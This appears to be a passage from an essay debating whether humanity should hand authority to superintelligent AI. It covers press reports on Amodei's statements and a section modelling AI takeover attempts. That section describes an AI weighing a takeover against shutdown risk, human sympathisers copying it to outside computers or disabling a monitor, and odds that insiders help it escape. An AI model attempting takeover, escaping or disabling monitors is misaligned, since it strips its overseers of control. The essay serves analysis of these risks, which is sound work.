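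Some people expect a handover without liking it. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that it wasn't his preferred outcome, but was much better than everyone dying. The writer Scott Alexander is more positive, and would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would get to agree.

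One argument for a handover is that humans make moral mistakes. An essay published by Forethought warns that AIs might lock in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century, and favors handing off to AIs that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions. This argument has force, since it is good that people in the eighteenth century couldn't lock in their views on slavery. But an AI that acted on its conclusions, whatever they were, might reach Metzinger's, and by then nobody could overrule it.

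In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November), Mills (2026) reported that, according to people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He has also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic.

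Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin (2026), *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*). Axios stood by its report. According to The Straits Times, Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

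These reports contain no evidence that anyone at Anthropic wants humans gone. Amodei's earlier remarks about safety-critical decisions are compatible with his denial, since a country can let software land its aeroplanes and still elect its government. His distinction is harder to apply when the task is itself part of governing, such as deciding which hospitals get money, because an AI that does this also decides who gets treated.

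According to Mills, supporters of handing decisions over to AI compare this to driving less once self-driving cars are safer. But a passenger still chooses the destination. People mostly agree that a car should avoid crashes, while much of politics is disagreement about which goals to pursue.

### Humans on both sides

Most of the models of war between humans and AI put all the humans on one side. Human helpers could change the result even if the AI's goals stayed the same. In Saklakov's model, a patient AI facing a 1% risk of shutdown per step should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 51%. If sympathisers raised that chance from 40% to 60%, by copying the AI to outside computers or disabling a monitor, the attempt would become worthwhile for the AI.

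AI Frontiers considers this a real danger. It cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because it would be fitter. These are one person's estimates, and being comfortable with extinction is very different from working to bring it about. But a few people could be enough to help an AI escape. Suppose 15% of AI professionals hold such views, and one in a hundred of those would secretly help. Among 1,000 employees with the necessary access, the chance that at least one would help is 78%. If those employees worked in 500 random pairs, and an escape required both members of a pair, the chance would fall to about one in 900, provided the helpers couldn't find each other.

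An essay in AI Frontiers calls for the government to block the influence of utilitarians at AI companies. Its evidence includes friendships and marriages between AI staff and members of effective altruism, a movement with utilitarian roots. These ties are weak evidence of what any of them would do, and the essay acknowledges that perhaps none would endorse extinction. Limiting what one person can do alone seems fairer and more reliable than investigating what employees believe.

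AIs could be on both sides too. An AI that supported human oversight might report a person trying to free another AI, and an AI planning a takeover would then have to guard against other AIs as well as humans.

People might also fight each other over a handover before any AI turned hostile. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, argues that almost nobody wants AI to run the world, and that supporters of a handover have not thought enough about the transition. Torres presents the conflict as a prediction and advocates only debate and persuasion. As in Goldstein's two-round example, opponents who expected to lose all their power after a handover would have a reason to act before it, even if its supporters sincerely promised to look after them. A reversible handover would give them less reason to fight, but its supporters would have to accept that humans might take back control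 and use it badly.
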